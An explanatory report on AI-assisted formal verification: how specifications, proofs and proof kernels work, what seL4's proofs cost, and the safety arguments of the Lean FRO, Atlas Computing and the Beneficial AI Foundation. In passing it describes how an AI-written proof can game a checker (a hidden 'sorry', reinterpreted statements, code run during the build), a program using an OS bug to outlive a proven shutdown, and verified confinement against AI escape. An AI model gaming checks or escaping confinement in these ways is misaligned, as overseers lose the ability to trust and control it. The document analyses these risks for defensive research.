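# Nonprofits and focused research organizations that build AI-assisted verification tools

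## Specifications, proofs and proof checkers

Formal verification is the use of machine-checked proofs to show that a program meets its specification, a precise logical statement of what the program must do or must never do. Most developers instead rely on testing, which means running the program on chosen inputs and checking the results. Testing finds many errors with little effort, but it covers only the inputs that somebody tried. A program that sorts ten 32-bit numbers has about 2 × 10⁹⁶ possible inputs, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them, while a proof covers them all. *Formal Methods*, a page by Galois, a company that sells verification work, compares this to Pythagoras' theorem, which mathematicians proved without measuring every right triangle.

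Four things take part, and they differ in who can produce them and in what an error does.

| Part | In the sorting example below | Who or what can produce it | Effect of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | A statement of what counts as correct sorting | A person, or a language model whose draft a person reads | The proof succeeds and the program still does the wrong thing |
| Code | The sorting function | A programmer or a language model | No valid proof exists |
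| Proof | An argument that the function meets the specification for every list | A specialist, an automatic solver or a language model | The checker rejects it |
| Checker | The program that examines the argument | A small team of experts | It may accept a proof of a false statement |

### A sorting function and its specification

The example is insertion sort, taken from *Sort*, a chapter of Software Foundations, an online textbook on verified programming. Insertion sort takes the numbers of a list one at a time and inserts each into its place in a new, sorted list. Given 3, 1, 2, it starts with an empty list, inserts 2, puts 1 before it, and then puts 3 after both, which gives 1, 2, 3.

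A specification needs a definition of "in order", and the textbook builds one from three clauses:

- The empty list is in order.
- Any list with a single element is in order.
- If x ≤ y, and a list beginning with y is in order, then the same list with x placed in front is also in order.

If a specification is too weak, a proof checker can accept a proof that a useless function meets it. A natural first attempt at specifying a sorting function is "for every list, the output is in order". A function that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets this specification, because the empty list is in order by definition. The proof takes one step, and the checker would accept it because the statement is true.

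The repair is a second requirement, that the output be a permutation of the input: the same elements, each occurring the same number of times. The counting matters. If the specification asked only that every number in the input appear somewhere in the output and the reverse, a function could turn 3, 3, 1 into 1, 3 and pass. Nor would the permutation requirement do on its own, since a function that returns its input untouched satisfies it. The full specification of a sorting function f is therefore:

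> for every list l, f(l) is a permutation of l, and f(l) is in order.

Even this specification leaves out time and memory use. The textbook describes how much of each insertion sort needs but doesn't prove anything about either. A function that tried every rearrangement of the list until it found an ordered one would also meet the specification, and for twenty numbers it might have to try 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements.

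The proof for insertion sort depends on the fact that inserting a number a into an ordered list leaves the list in order. If the list is empty, the result has one element and the second clause applies. If a is no larger than the first element h, then a goes in front and the third clause applies. Otherwise h stays in front and the function inserts a into the rest of the list. Because the rest is shorter, we can assume by induction that it is still in order after the insertion. It now begins either with a or with the element that used to follow h, and both are at least as large as h, so the third clause applies again. A similar proof shows that insertion doesn't lose or duplicate any elements. Since the sort is only repeated insertion, both properties hold for its output.

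### Why an untrusted author can write the proof

A proof assistant is software that lets people write definitions and proofs and checks them automatically. Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013, is also a programming language, so code and proofs can be in the same file. The sorting chapter uses another proof assistant, Rocq, under its older name, Coq.

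Users of a proof assistant usually give commands called tactics, each of which builds part of the proof automatically, instead of writing out every logical step. In the sorting chapter, the second tactic in the proof about insertion is `induction`, which replaces the single goal with three smaller ones, one for each clause of the definition of "in order". Further tactics prove these goals. Together, the tactics produce a proof term, a complete record of the argument in the system's basic logic.

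That term then goes to the kernel, the small part of the proof assistant that checks every proof and must itself be correct. According to Lean's reference manual, the Lean kernel only checks proof terms, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the system. If a faulty tactic produces a faulty term, the kernel rejects it.

Like a tactic, a language model can look for a proof that the kernel then checks. Finding a proof takes search and ideas, and may take many failed attempts, while checking one only requires comparing each step with fixed rules. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this makes proofs one of the best uses of language models, because if the model hallucinates, the checker rejects the result and the model has to try again. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, writes that a suitable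 kernel has a few thousand lines, few enough for people to audit completely, and that the model, the automation and the human guidance do not need to be trusted. He is chief architect of the organization that develops Lean and has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument does not rely on his authority.

The reliability of a proof check depends on the kernel, which can contain a soundness bug, an error that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. One defence is to check the same proof with several kernels written by different people, since all of them would have to wrongly accept the proof for the error to go unnoticed. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) presented the first complete alternative to Lean's C++ kernel. It runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the original and can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. By June 2026, Lean (2026) listed at least two more,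 both written in the programming language Rust.

An author can also cheat without touching the kernel. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof. If a model left one in the fact about insertion, the editor would still mark the final theorem about sorting as successful. A user can catch this by asking Lean to list the axioms the theorem depends on, which will include the placeholder. Subtler tricks can change how Lean interprets the theorem's wording, or run harmful code while the proof is being built. Lean's reference manual therefore puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as deliberately malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends that a person write the theorem statement in a separate trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the model's proof in a sandbox, replays it through one or more kernels, and checks that it proves the theorem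 in that file.

The trusted computing base is everything that must still be correct for a proof about software to mean what readers think it means. With comparator, it includes Lean's logic, the tool itself, the sandbox, and the statement in the trusted file. Comparator also relies on the kernels not all sharing the same bug. When someone runs the program, the compiler and the hardware usually have to be trusted too.

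### Why nothing comparable checks the specification

The statement in the trusted file is the hard part to check. A kernel can check a proof against the statement because both are formal objects, but it cannot check whether the statement is the right one, because that depends on what somebody wanted, which is not formal. A later copy of the textbook chapter, *Sort*, answers the question of how to prove that one has the right specification with "Actually, you cannot."

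One of several partial remedies, used in the textbook, is to state the requirement in two ways and prove them equivalent. "In order" can also mean that for any two positions i < j, the element at i is no larger than the element at j, and students prove that this definition is equivalent to the three clauses. The exercise would expose a mistake in either definition, but not the missing permutation requirement, because the empty list satisfies both definitions.

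De Moura suggests using a slow program that is obviously correct as the specification for a fast one. This works well for sorting and other tasks where such a program exists. He also argues that trying to prove a property exposes wrong assumptions, because they lead to steps that nobody can prove. This is true when a specification requires too much, but a proof attempt won't reveal that a specification requires too little, because that makes the proof easier, as the empty-list function shows.

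A specification gives people less to read than the code does. For the operating system kernel seL4, the largest example in this section, Klein and colleagues (2009) reported that the abstract specification was a third of the size of the C code when both were in the same notation. They also conceded that their proof could not guarantee that the specification describes what users expect. Kleppmann expects this to become the main difficulty as proofs become automatic, and thinks that AI could help by translating between formal and natural language, though some subtleties might be lost. For software with social consequences, such as voting systems and medical devices, De Moura says that a specification also encodes values, so somebody has to decide what "correct" means before anyone can prove it.

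### Proof assistants and solver-backed languages

Dafny and Verus belong to a different family of tools. Dafny is a programming language with specifications built in, and Verus adds them to Rust. The programmer annotates each function with what it assumes and what it guarantees, and the tool turns the annotated code into logical formulas called verification conditions. If they all hold, the code meets its specification. For insertion, one condition would be that if a ≤ h and the list beginning with h is in order, then the list with a placed before h is in order. According to its user guide, Dafny checks these conditions using an intermediate tool called Boogie and an SMT solver, typically Z3. An SMT solver is a program that automatically decides whether formulas about numbers, arrays and similar objects can be true.

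When this works, the programmer writes little or no proof. It works best on simple properties. According to Verus's guide, solvers usually cannot do induction unaided, and the sorting proof above needs induction. The programmer has to supply it, which in Verus means writing a recursive function whose guarantee expresses the assumption about shorter lists. The advantage, according to Microsoft's *Practical, High-Performance Verification in Rust*, is that programmers can stay within Rust instead of learning a new language.

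De Moura has two complaints about this approach. He argues that a solver that returns only pass or fail gives a language model nothing to learn from, whereas a proof assistant shows the remaining goal after every tactic. He also says that solver-backed proofs tend to break when the solver changes version or when someone rewords a specification without changing its meaning. De Moura co-wrote Z3, and in *Lean* (de Moura, 2025) he cites the brittleness of Z3-based proofs as the background to starting Lean. The first complaint is somewhat overstated, since Dafny reports which condition failed and where. The second is harder to dismiss for anyone who has to keep proofs working for years.

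The tools also differ in what their users must trust. A Dafny user relies on the translation into conditions and on the solver. Both are large programs, and no small kernel checks the result. Solver-based and kernel-based tools are starting to overlap, though. Lean now has a tactic, `grind`, that uses solver techniques but still produces an ordinary proof term for the kernel to check.

### What proofs cost before language models

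The best-documented figure for human effort comes from seL4, a microkernel (the minimal core of an operating system) whose developers finished proving its C code correct in July 2009. The code was 8,700 lines long, and the proof, written in the proof assistant Isabelle, was 200,000. *Proof Statistics*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the proof at about 3,500 printed pages. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20.

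Kleppmann converts this into 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work for every line of code. The half-day figure slightly overstates the work a second project would have needed, because nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that others could reuse. The remaining 11 person-years come to about a quarter of a day per line.

Most of the work went into invariants, which are facts about the system's data that every operation must preserve. Insertion sort has only one difficult invariant, that the list built so far is in order. The seL4 team proved more than 150, many of them interlocking, and these took 80 per cent of the effort in the larger of the proof's two stages. Invariants also made changes laborious. One new feature altered less than 5 per cent of the code but required about a person-year of new proof. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) observe in *Comprehensive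 Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that this kind of proving needs human intervention and creativity throughout. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people know how to do it.

The proof of the C code uncovered 144 defects, after testing and use by students had found 16. Klein and colleagues calculated that the kernel and proof together cost $362 per line, compared with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a security certification that gives less assurance. The comparison is relevant only to developers who would have paid for certification. Kleppmann argues that for most other software, the expected cost of bugs was lower than the cost of proving them absent, and that users bore much of the cost of bugs anyway.

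These figures are for proofs that people wrote by hand. In December 2025 Kleppmann still thought that a specialist had to guide a language model through such work. Less than three months later de Moura reported that Claude, a general-purpose model, had rewritten the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, with what he calls minimal human guidance. As he acknowledges, zlib is a much easier target than an operating system kernel, because it has a clear written standard and no concurrent processes. The theorem also has a gap like the one in the sorting example, because a pair of functions that only copied the data would satisfy it. The Lean version first had to pass zlib's ordinary test suite, which ruled that out.

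### Three organizations

The Lean Focused Research Organization develops Lean, including its kernel and tactics. De Moura and Sebastian Ullrich launched the organization in August 2023 (de Moura, *Lean*, 2026). A focused research organization is a time-limited nonprofit team, run like a startup, that builds one piece of scientific infrastructure as a public good. Atlas Computing has worked on tools that help people write specifications. The Beneficial AI Foundation produced a 2025 benchmark for vericoding, in which a language model receives a formal specification and must write both the code and the proof that the code meets it.

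## The argument that verification tools make AI safer, and the objections

All three organizations rely on the fact that people can check a proof without trusting the AI system that wrote it, but they differ in what they want proved. The Beneficial AI Foundation wants verified code to replace powerful AI systems. Atlas Computing wants proofs to accompany the software and other output that AI systems produce. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO) maintains a proof assistant and lets its users decide what to prove.

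Each position amounts to a theory of change, a group's account of how its work is supposed to produce the outcome it wants. The groups do not present these accounts as numbered steps in their papers and roadmaps, but doing so makes it easier to see which step an objection affects.

### Running proved code instead of the network

The Beneficial AI Foundation's approach goes back to a paper by Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, were concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Their argument runs as follows:

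1. An AGI, or a person using one, will look for any gap in a safeguard. Tests can reveal gaps but cannot show that none are left.
2. A proof can show this, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.
3. Large neural networks are too messy for such proofs, but AI can turn what a network has learned into ordinary code.
4. AI will soon be able to prove that this code meets a specification, and people will need to understand only the specification and a short proof checker.
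5. Hardware can refuse to run any code that arrives without a valid proof.

People would then get the benefits of a powerful network without ever deploying the network itself.

The third step is unusual. A neural network is a large set of numbers that training adjusts until the network performs well. Networks learn better than other programs because a developer can calculate how a small change in each number affects the error. This advantage no longer matters once training ends, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect an ordinary program that uses the method the network learned to run just as fast. They say a language model can write that program directly, or a second AI system can work out the method by studying the network's internal numbers. The second approach automates mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how networks compute their answers.

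In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described a small demonstration with Ziming Liu. They trained a network to add binary numbers, and an automated process then examined the network and produced Python code for the method it had learned. They moved the code to Dafny and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including those not in the training set.

The hardware step extends an older idea, proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. Such code comes with a proof that it follows certain rules, and the machine checks the proof before running the code. Tegmark and Omohundro want the same check on physical equipment. A DNA synthesis machine would make a sequence only after checking a proof that the sequence is safe, and a data-centre processor would run only certified programs. They would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move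 to the processors that run AGIs and the factories that make those processors.

Tegmark and Omohundro's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI", and they support the claim with Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from them. A computer has finitely many states, so they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a capable AGI may find. This is correct as long as the axioms describe the machine completely. But the theorem does not guarantee a proof short enough for anyone to find, and one gigabyte of memory has about 2<sup>8,000,000,000</sup> possible states. A system could be safe even if nobody ever proves it, so the theorem does not show that every other approach to safety must fail.

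The Beneficial AI Foundation adopted the plan. Its job posting for a research scientist to work with Tegmark describes the core idea as deploying "AI-written verified code" in place of untrusted networks. In another talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) compared this to a scientist who discovers a new way to fly a rocket to the space station. Nobody would have the scientist fly the rocket, he said, because the scientist can write the method as code for others to verify.

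The foundation's notice also refers to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which describes a more general design with three parts:

- The world model describes how the AI system's outputs would affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states, in terms of that model, which outcomes are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI system meets the specification, relative to the model. This can be a complete proof, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate of such a limit that improves with more computation.

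In this design, the verifier can examine the network's individual outputs, so nobody has to extract code from the network, which remains as hard to understand as before.

### Cheap proofs for software and AI output

Atlas Computing's theory does not require a proof about a whole AI system, and the work is supposed to be useful even if it stops halfway.

1. AI systems produce code and other output faster than people can review it.
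2. Some AI capabilities reduce risk more than they add to it, and writing specifications and proofs is one of them.
3. If tools make this cheap, users can demand evidence with every output, and a program without any machine learning can check the evidence.
4. If such products are easy and rewarding to build, developers will put effort into them that would otherwise go into riskier, more general AI.

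There is good evidence for the first premise. De Moura cites reports from Google and Microsoft that AI generates 25 to 30 per cent of their new code. He also describes a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's AI agents wrote in two weeks for less than $20,000. At the time, AI could not yet prove the compiler correct. Miyazono, Atlas Computing's chief executive, likewise starts the talk *Formally Scalable AI Oversight Through Specifications* from the strain that more capable AI puts on human review.

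Atlas Computing differs most from other AI developers on the second premise. In its announcement, it calls the capabilities it wants "asymmetrically risk-reducing". Its *Sourcing owners for neglected AI risks* explains the asymmetry with an example from cybersecurity. A common proposal is to have one AI system find vulnerabilities and another fix them, but attackers could use the first system as a weapon. A tool that proves software correct does not have to produce a list of ways to break in. Atlas Computing adds that a developer could prove that updated software has no bugs without knowing what the old bugs were. This is true only of bugs that violate the specification.

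For the third premise, the announcement draws a comparison with Constitutional AI, in which a language model judges outputs against written principles that are too nuanced for a simple program to enforce. Atlas Computing would keep these principles but add a formal specification as a minimum standard that a program can check without judgement.

The fourth premise is the hope that incentives will draw research towards defensive capabilities. Miyazono (2024) wrote in *Atlas Computing updates* that the group could direct research this way by showing that such products are easy and rewarding to build. But a company can sell verified software and still develop general AI, so commercial success alone would not redirect research.

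### Maintaining a shared proof assistant

The Lean FRO's case concerns who does the maintenance.

1. Mathematicians, programmers and AI developers need many of the same things from a proof assistant, including fast checking, libraries, documentation and automation.
2. Universities and companies leave part of this work undone, because it produces neither research papers nor a product to sell.
3. A nonprofit team can do the work for some years and then hand it over to a lasting foundation.
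4. A language model that writes Lean can supply a proof along with its code, so a better Lean makes AI-written code easier to trust.

The second premise is the general case for focused research organizations, and the Lean FRO mentions it only in passing. In its second-year roadmap, the Lean FRO says it will, if resources allow, explore AI work that is "out of scope for academic and commercial entities". Its parent organization, Convergent Research, describes "shared infrastructure" on its *Lean FRO* page that lets anyone verify a theorem without relying on an institution's reputation.

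The Lean FRO does not present any of this as protection against catastrophe in its own documents. In July 2023 the Lean FRO (2023) announced itself as a nonprofit for advancing the "Formal Mathematics revolution". Its second-year roadmap added "trustworthy AI-driven code synthesis" to its aims. The Lean FRO's (2026) plan for September 2026 to February 2027 includes independent proof checking and tools for AI agents, but does not mention catastrophic risk. A donor who funds the FRO to reduce that risk therefore has to assume that the plans of Tegmark or Atlas Computing will work and will need Lean.

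### What a proof leaves out

A proof about a program applies to the program's behavior as its programming language defines it. For example, a developer might prove that a program switches itself off within a day. If the program can exploit a bug in the operating system to rewrite itself, it may run longer, even though the proof contains no error.

Quinn Dougherty, who works on verification for AI safety, calls this the world-spec gap in his newsletter, *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025). His example is the side-channel attack, in which an attacker learns a secret from something the proof ignores, such as how long a computation takes or how much power it draws. In a much simpler case, the theorem about the compression library zlib covers only inputs smaller than 1 GiB, although the plain-language requirement has no size limit, as AI Engineer (2026) points out in a conference summary.

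Some critics think the gap is too wide for any proof about AGI. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who notes that a proof based on today's physics may become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. He also doubts that anyone can prove that an AGI will keep its original goals, except for imaginary designs that would need too much computation to run.

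*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers the point about physics. Current theories seem completely accurate within certain limits, and quantum gravity, for instance, appears to make no difference to present AI systems. The specification can therefore require the system to stay within those limits, but building and verifying a world model from the laws of physics would take immense computation.

Omohundro narrows the claim instead. He wants engineers to describe a class of attackers and then prove that none of them can, for example, obtain a cryptographic key. Attackers outside the class remain a danger, and the 2023 paper lists several such problems for future research. One is an attack on a computer chip in which a hidden capacitor slowly charges and eventually opens a back door.

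Tegmark and Omohundro reject testing because a superintelligent adversary will find whatever the tests missed, but the same adversary would look for whatever the world model left out. A proof still helps, since it rules out every attack the model covers, though it cannot provide the certainty they promise. Ordinary software security doesn't need that certainty. Atlas Computing's argument requires only that attackers with limited time and money are worse off when the easy routes no longer work.

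Dougherty has moved in this direction too. His newsletter used to have "GSAI", for guaranteed safe AI, in its title. He says he dropped the term partly because "guarantee" doesn't suggest the Swiss cheese model, safety engineers' image of several imperfect layers of protection whose holes don't line up.

### Writing a specification for harm

Two short requirements were enough to specify sorting, but nobody has a comparable definition of harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalize in general, although theoretical proposals exist. A specification for a chess program only has to describe inputs and outputs, because the rules determine which moves are legal. A specification about harm also has to describe what happens after an output leaves the computer and define which patterns in the data count as a person.

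People are also hard to put into a world model, because a model of human behaviour that was both accurate and readable would itself be an AGI. The paper works around this by including every action a person might take in the world model, without predicting which one they will choose. The guarantee would then hold whatever people did, but it would be much harder to obtain, because the system would have to remain safe under the worst combination of human actions.

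Tegmark and Omohundro reply that verification can do a great deal before anyone solves this problem. They suggest starting with requirements that are easy to state, such as that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. This rule is less simple than they suggest, since a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials. Still, a programmer can discuss and improve it, which nobody can do with "don't harm humans".

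Atlas Computing proposed a way to apply verification to some physical harms. It wanted to organize a competition to forecast the toxicity of chemicals, hoping that a list of measurable biological effects could serve as a specification language. That would cover one kind of harm for which laboratories can test the predictions.

Ordinary software has a related difficulty, which Dougherty calls the elicitation problem: finding out what users want and checking that a formal statement captures it. This work remains even if models get better at writing proofs. In late 2025 Dougherty urged funders to support an organization devoted to the problem and asked whether anyone was working on it. Atlas Computing had already announced plans for tools that derive specifications from existing code or plain language. *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software*, by Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues, makes elicitation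 the first part of its research plan. The *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* from ARIA, a British public research funder, includes research on how people and AI can write and review formal documents together.

### Whether verification addresses the largest risks

In 2021, Dougherty had asked the more basic question of whether experts in proof tools could do much to prevent an existential catastrophe from AI. He had used proof assistants and enjoyed the work, but he estimated a probability of between two thirds and three quarters that the answer was no.

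His main reason was that he expected catastrophe to come from the accumulated effects of many systems pursuing slightly wrong aims. Software with fewer errors may not prevent this, because each system may be doing exactly what its developers specified. He asked advocates of verification for a threat model (a detailed account of how things go wrong) in which the outcome depended on whether a program met a particular specification.

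He also doubted that the software industry would listen. To illustrate this, he wrote a story in which researchers discover a new way of training AI in 2035, but nobody publishes a complete formal specification of it until 2043. By then companies have built careless versions into their products, and the specification has no effect. There is some historical support for his doubt in a 1995 concession by Tony Hoare, a pioneer of formal methods, that the world did not suffer significantly from the problems his field had set out to solve. Most failures came from poor analysis of requirements or poor management.

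Advocates have answered the doubt about adoption by predicting that demand will rise. A project plan, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, argues that societies respond to threats only after harm has occurred, and that an AI-powered attack on the power grid or the financial system would create huge demand for secure infrastructure, which groups that had prepared could meet. Part of this has already happened, though no single disaster caused it. In autumn 2026 Cade Metz reported in the New York Times that leading AI systems could find and exploit software flaws quickly, and that the internet faced its biggest cybersecurity threat in decades. Hoare made his remark when finding an obscure bug took a skilled person, and many bugs did no harm because nobody found them.

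Dougherty's newsletter now focuses on a case that meets his own demand for a threat model. He wants to use verified software to keep AI systems from escaping the environment they run in. The specification does matter in this case, because one flaw in the barrier could be enough to let a system out. But confinement does little about systems that people have deliberately connected to the economy, so the worry about accumulated effects remains.

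### From binary addition to large networks

Binary addition is close to the best possible case for turning a network into code. The method is short and programmers already know it. Addition also has a mathematical definition, so Tegmark and Liu had something to prove their program against. A network that recognizes faces or holds a conversation has neither advantage. Even if someone extracted a program from it, they would still need to specify what counts as a correct answer.

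In the 2023 talk, Tegmark suggested that most of the numbers in a large language model store facts rather than algorithms. He hoped researchers could separate out the small algorithmic part and prove things about it. But such a proof would not show that the stored facts were true, and a sound algorithm can still produce a dangerous answer from false information.

Tegmark and Omohundro themselves wrote that an AI system may need AGI-level intelligence before it can turn all of its own knowledge into code, which some researchers think would be too late. As an alternative, they proposed having a second AI system study the first, but this depends on interpretability research, which they said people still did mostly by hand.

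By November 2025 Tegmark was more optimistic, and conjectured that as a neural network becomes more capable, a larger share of its knowledge can be turned into code. He argued that cats cannot write down any of what they know, people can write down a modest part, and a superintelligent system should be able to write down more. This is weak evidence because it compares two species and no neural networks. It also doesn't establish how much knowledge would remain only in the network, and companies would have a commercial reason to run the network for whatever the extracted code could not do.

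The plan therefore depends on law as well as technology. Tegmark wants governments to ban AGI that has no quantitative safety bounds, much as they ban drugs without data on side effects. He and Omohundro also call for a global standard that requires makers of powerful hardware to block unproved code. If one large manufacturer did not adopt the standard, developers could run unproved code on its chips.

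A less ambitious version of the plan avoids most of these difficulties. Developers can keep the network as it is, use it for vericoding, and run only the code that it proves. The Beneficial AI Foundation takes this approach in its practical work. According to Tegmark, the foundation builds open-source vericoding tools and is using them to verify the messaging app Signal. This work can succeed without extraction from large networks, and it can make a messaging app safer even if companies continue to deploy neural networks everywhere else. In that case, though, it supports Atlas Computing's argument more than Tegmark's.

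### Proof checkers as a training signal

In reinforcement learning, an AI system makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens the behavior that earned rewards. Most tasks need a person or another model to judge the attempts, but a proof checker accepts or rejects each one automatically, giving developers a reliable reward with little effort. Metz describes how AI systems learn this way to write better Lean and eventually solve problems that leading mathematicians had failed to solve.

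The Lean FRO welcomes this use. Its second-year roadmap calls Lean's logic "a unique training environment for logic and reasoning", and the organization promised to provide Lean datasets to the AI company Mistral and other partners. If practice on proofs improves a model's reasoning in general, then work on Lean speeds up the AI progress that worries Tegmark and Atlas Computing. Extraction could do the same, because people who understand how a network solves a problem may be able to build a stronger one.

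Dougherty, who wants verification to succeed, shares some of this concern. In *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* he discusses companies that hope to generate programs by searching through their logical structure instead of predicting text. He writes that he has some ideas for doing this but will not publish them, because he is not convinced that the defensive uses would outweigh the other uses and does not think society is ready.

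Two replies weaken the objection. First, Lean is not the only proof checker, so AI companies could train on Isabelle, Rocq or Metamath, whose checker takes about 300 lines of Python. Without the Lean FRO, the training would probably have been less convenient and taken somewhat longer, but it would still have been possible. Second, the training gives models a skill that the safety arguments depend on, since proofs will only become easy to produce if models get good at writing them.

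Which of the two effects is larger is an empirical question, and the answer depends mostly on how far skill at proofs carries over to other abilities. Atlas Computing asserts in its announcement that its tools favour risk reduction, but gives no measurement. Its case is strongest for tools that help people write and read specifications, because these give a model no automatic reward. The case is weaker for tools that mainly make models better at finding proofs.

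### What is left for nonprofits

When these groups began, few companies offered AI that could write proofs about software, but that has changed. Metz names the startups &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, as companies that hope to verify the world's software with Lean. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who co-founded &Truth, told him that something is now possible that wasn't before. The Lean FRO reports that another startup, Pramaana Labs, emerged in June 2026 with $27 million for verification based on Lean.

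A small nonprofit will struggle to justify building another proof-writing model when its competitors have more computing power and can earn money from the result. It can more easily justify work that companies need but have reasons not to do, or not to do alone.

A company that sells AI-written proofs gains whenever a checker accepts them, so its customers have good reason to want a checker the company does not control. Lean hosts a public site where anyone can submit an independent kernel, and the Lean FRO's latest roadmap includes plans for a command that rechecks a proof with every kernel shipped with Lean. The FRO still has ties to the industry. De Moura, its chief architect, also works for Amazon Web Services, and in July 2026 Amazon made the largest single donation in the FRO's history. Users are protected less by the FRO's legal form than by the open-source code, which anyone can inspect,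 and by the freedom to write another kernel.

Companies also choose to verify software whose owners can pay. Dougherty observes that Logical Intelligence's customers appear to come from cryptocurrency and decentralized finance. Widely used open-source software may have no owner with the money or motive to commission a proof, and neither may public specifications that many programs could share. Atlas Computing says it is a nonprofit because, if its approach turns out to be the best way to reduce AI risk, anyone who follows the best safety practices should be able to use it. Companies sometimes publish open resources, such as Google DeepMind's collection of unsolved mathematical conjectures stated in Lean, but they can stop when their priorities change.

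The boundary between the two kinds of work keeps moving. According to Atlas Computing, the researcher Jason Gross ran experiments suggesting that existing AI was good enough for meaningful progress on verification, then left to start a company, Theorem Labs. By 2026 Atlas Computing had changed its strategy and was looking for other people to take over neglected problems. The Lean FRO has replaced its yearly roadmaps with six-month ones because, it says, its field changes too quickly for yearly plans.

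## The Lean Focused Research Organization: structure, money and staff

The Lean FRO maintains a proof checker, gives it away and is funded by donations. Many of the companies that sell AI-written proofs, or plan to, depend on this checker. The founders set the organization up to run for five years, until August 2028. The time limit and the rest of the arrangement come from a proposal for a new kind of scientific institution.

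### The gap between university labs and startups

Rodriques and Marblestone (2020), in *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*, explained why universities and companies both neglect shared research tools. Universities reward individual credit, so a researcher has little reason to spend years on one part of a shared engineering project. Companies do reward teamwork, but they cannot easily make money from tools that anyone can use for free.

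They asked the next US administration for about $1 billion to fund sixteen organizations that would build such tools. Each would have a chief executive and full-time staff, and would answer to its funders instead of shareholders. Each would receive $25–75 million over five to seven years, roughly ten times a typical academic grant, and produce one well-defined tool, dataset or process.

The time limit was meant to keep these organizations from drifting from their purpose or growing stale. Each would have an end point set in advance, and funders would renew it only in exceptional cases. As it closed, the users of its output would meet to arrange what came next, such as a company, a larger public project or a facility to maintain the tool.

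Lean fits most of this description. In *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, an interview by the Federation of American Scientists, Rodriques gave a verifiable language for mathematics as an example of a suitable project. The time limit fits less well. A programming language needs people to fix bugs and publish new versions for as long as anyone uses it, whereas a map of a mouse brain stays useful after the team that made it disbands. Anyone who funds Lean for five years therefore also has to consider how it will be maintained afterward.

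Private donors took up the idea before the government did. In 2021, Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that starts and oversees FROs. It has raised almost $400 million from more than 30 individuals and institutions, according to Convergent Research's *About us*, and has started about ten FROs in fields including brain mapping and ocean carbon. It looks for neglected problems, brings founders and funders together, and acts as the new FRO's parent organization. In the interview with FAS, Marblestone said this gives a new FRO operational support, experienced governance and contact with other FROs, so its founders do not have to work everything out alone. Convergent also sends its FROs' plans to outside experts for review.

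### A subsidiary with a small board

De Moura and Ullrich announced the Lean FRO on 25 July 2023 and began its first working year in August, so its documents give both months as the founding date. The Lean FRO's *Mission* (2023) says that the organization has five years to "empower Lean towards self-sustainability". De Moura, Lean's creator, also left Microsoft Research in 2023, after 17 years, to join Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business.

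Although it is a subsidiary of Convergent Research, the FRO has its own board. An undated and probably older page of the Lean FRO lists three directors:

- Adam Marblestone, of Convergent Research
- Leonardo de Moura, of Amazon Web Services
- Jeremy Avigad, of Carnegie Mellon University

The same page lists five strategic advisers. Two, Simone Severini and de Moura, work for AWS. The others are Lars Bergstrom of Google, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, and Corinna Calhoun of the FRO.

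De Moura's main job is in the Automated Reasoning Group at AWS. He is the FRO's chief architect "in his spare time", according to his Convergent Research profile. Ullrich is the head of engineering.

### From a few engineers to nineteen

In *The Lean Focused Research Organization*, slides from 2023, Ullrich showed a small team and promised three more people by the end of the year. By August 2024 the Lean FRO had hired eleven people. *Report from the FRO* (Breitner, 2025), a talk from October 2025, showed 22 names, including both founders. One of the 22, Johan Commelin, leads a separate organization, the Mathlib Initiative. In December 2025, *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2025) put the number of members at 19. Breitner's slide may have included people who had left or who worked mainly elsewhere.

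Part of the growth came from a $5 million gift to the FRO in July 2025 from Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets. The gift was for a team under Jason Reed that would make Lean easier to use. In a later talk also titled *The State of Lean*, De Moura (2026) described this team as one principal and four senior engineers, all hired by January. Gallego Arias, a senior research engineer at the FRO, works on its main product, a shared workbench for mathematicians.

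Many of the staff came from Lean's own users, and individuals are responsible for large parts of the system. The Lean FRO's first roadmap assigned the build system, package manager and package registry to Mac Malone, and the editor extension and its server to Marc Huisinga. David Thrane Christiansen handled the reference manual and the software for writing it. Joe Hendrix led the standard library, but his name was missing from Breitner's slide. By January 2026, de Moura was crediting Markus Himmel with putting the library on a reliable footing. The FRO can evidently replace the lead of a major component while it has money for salaries.

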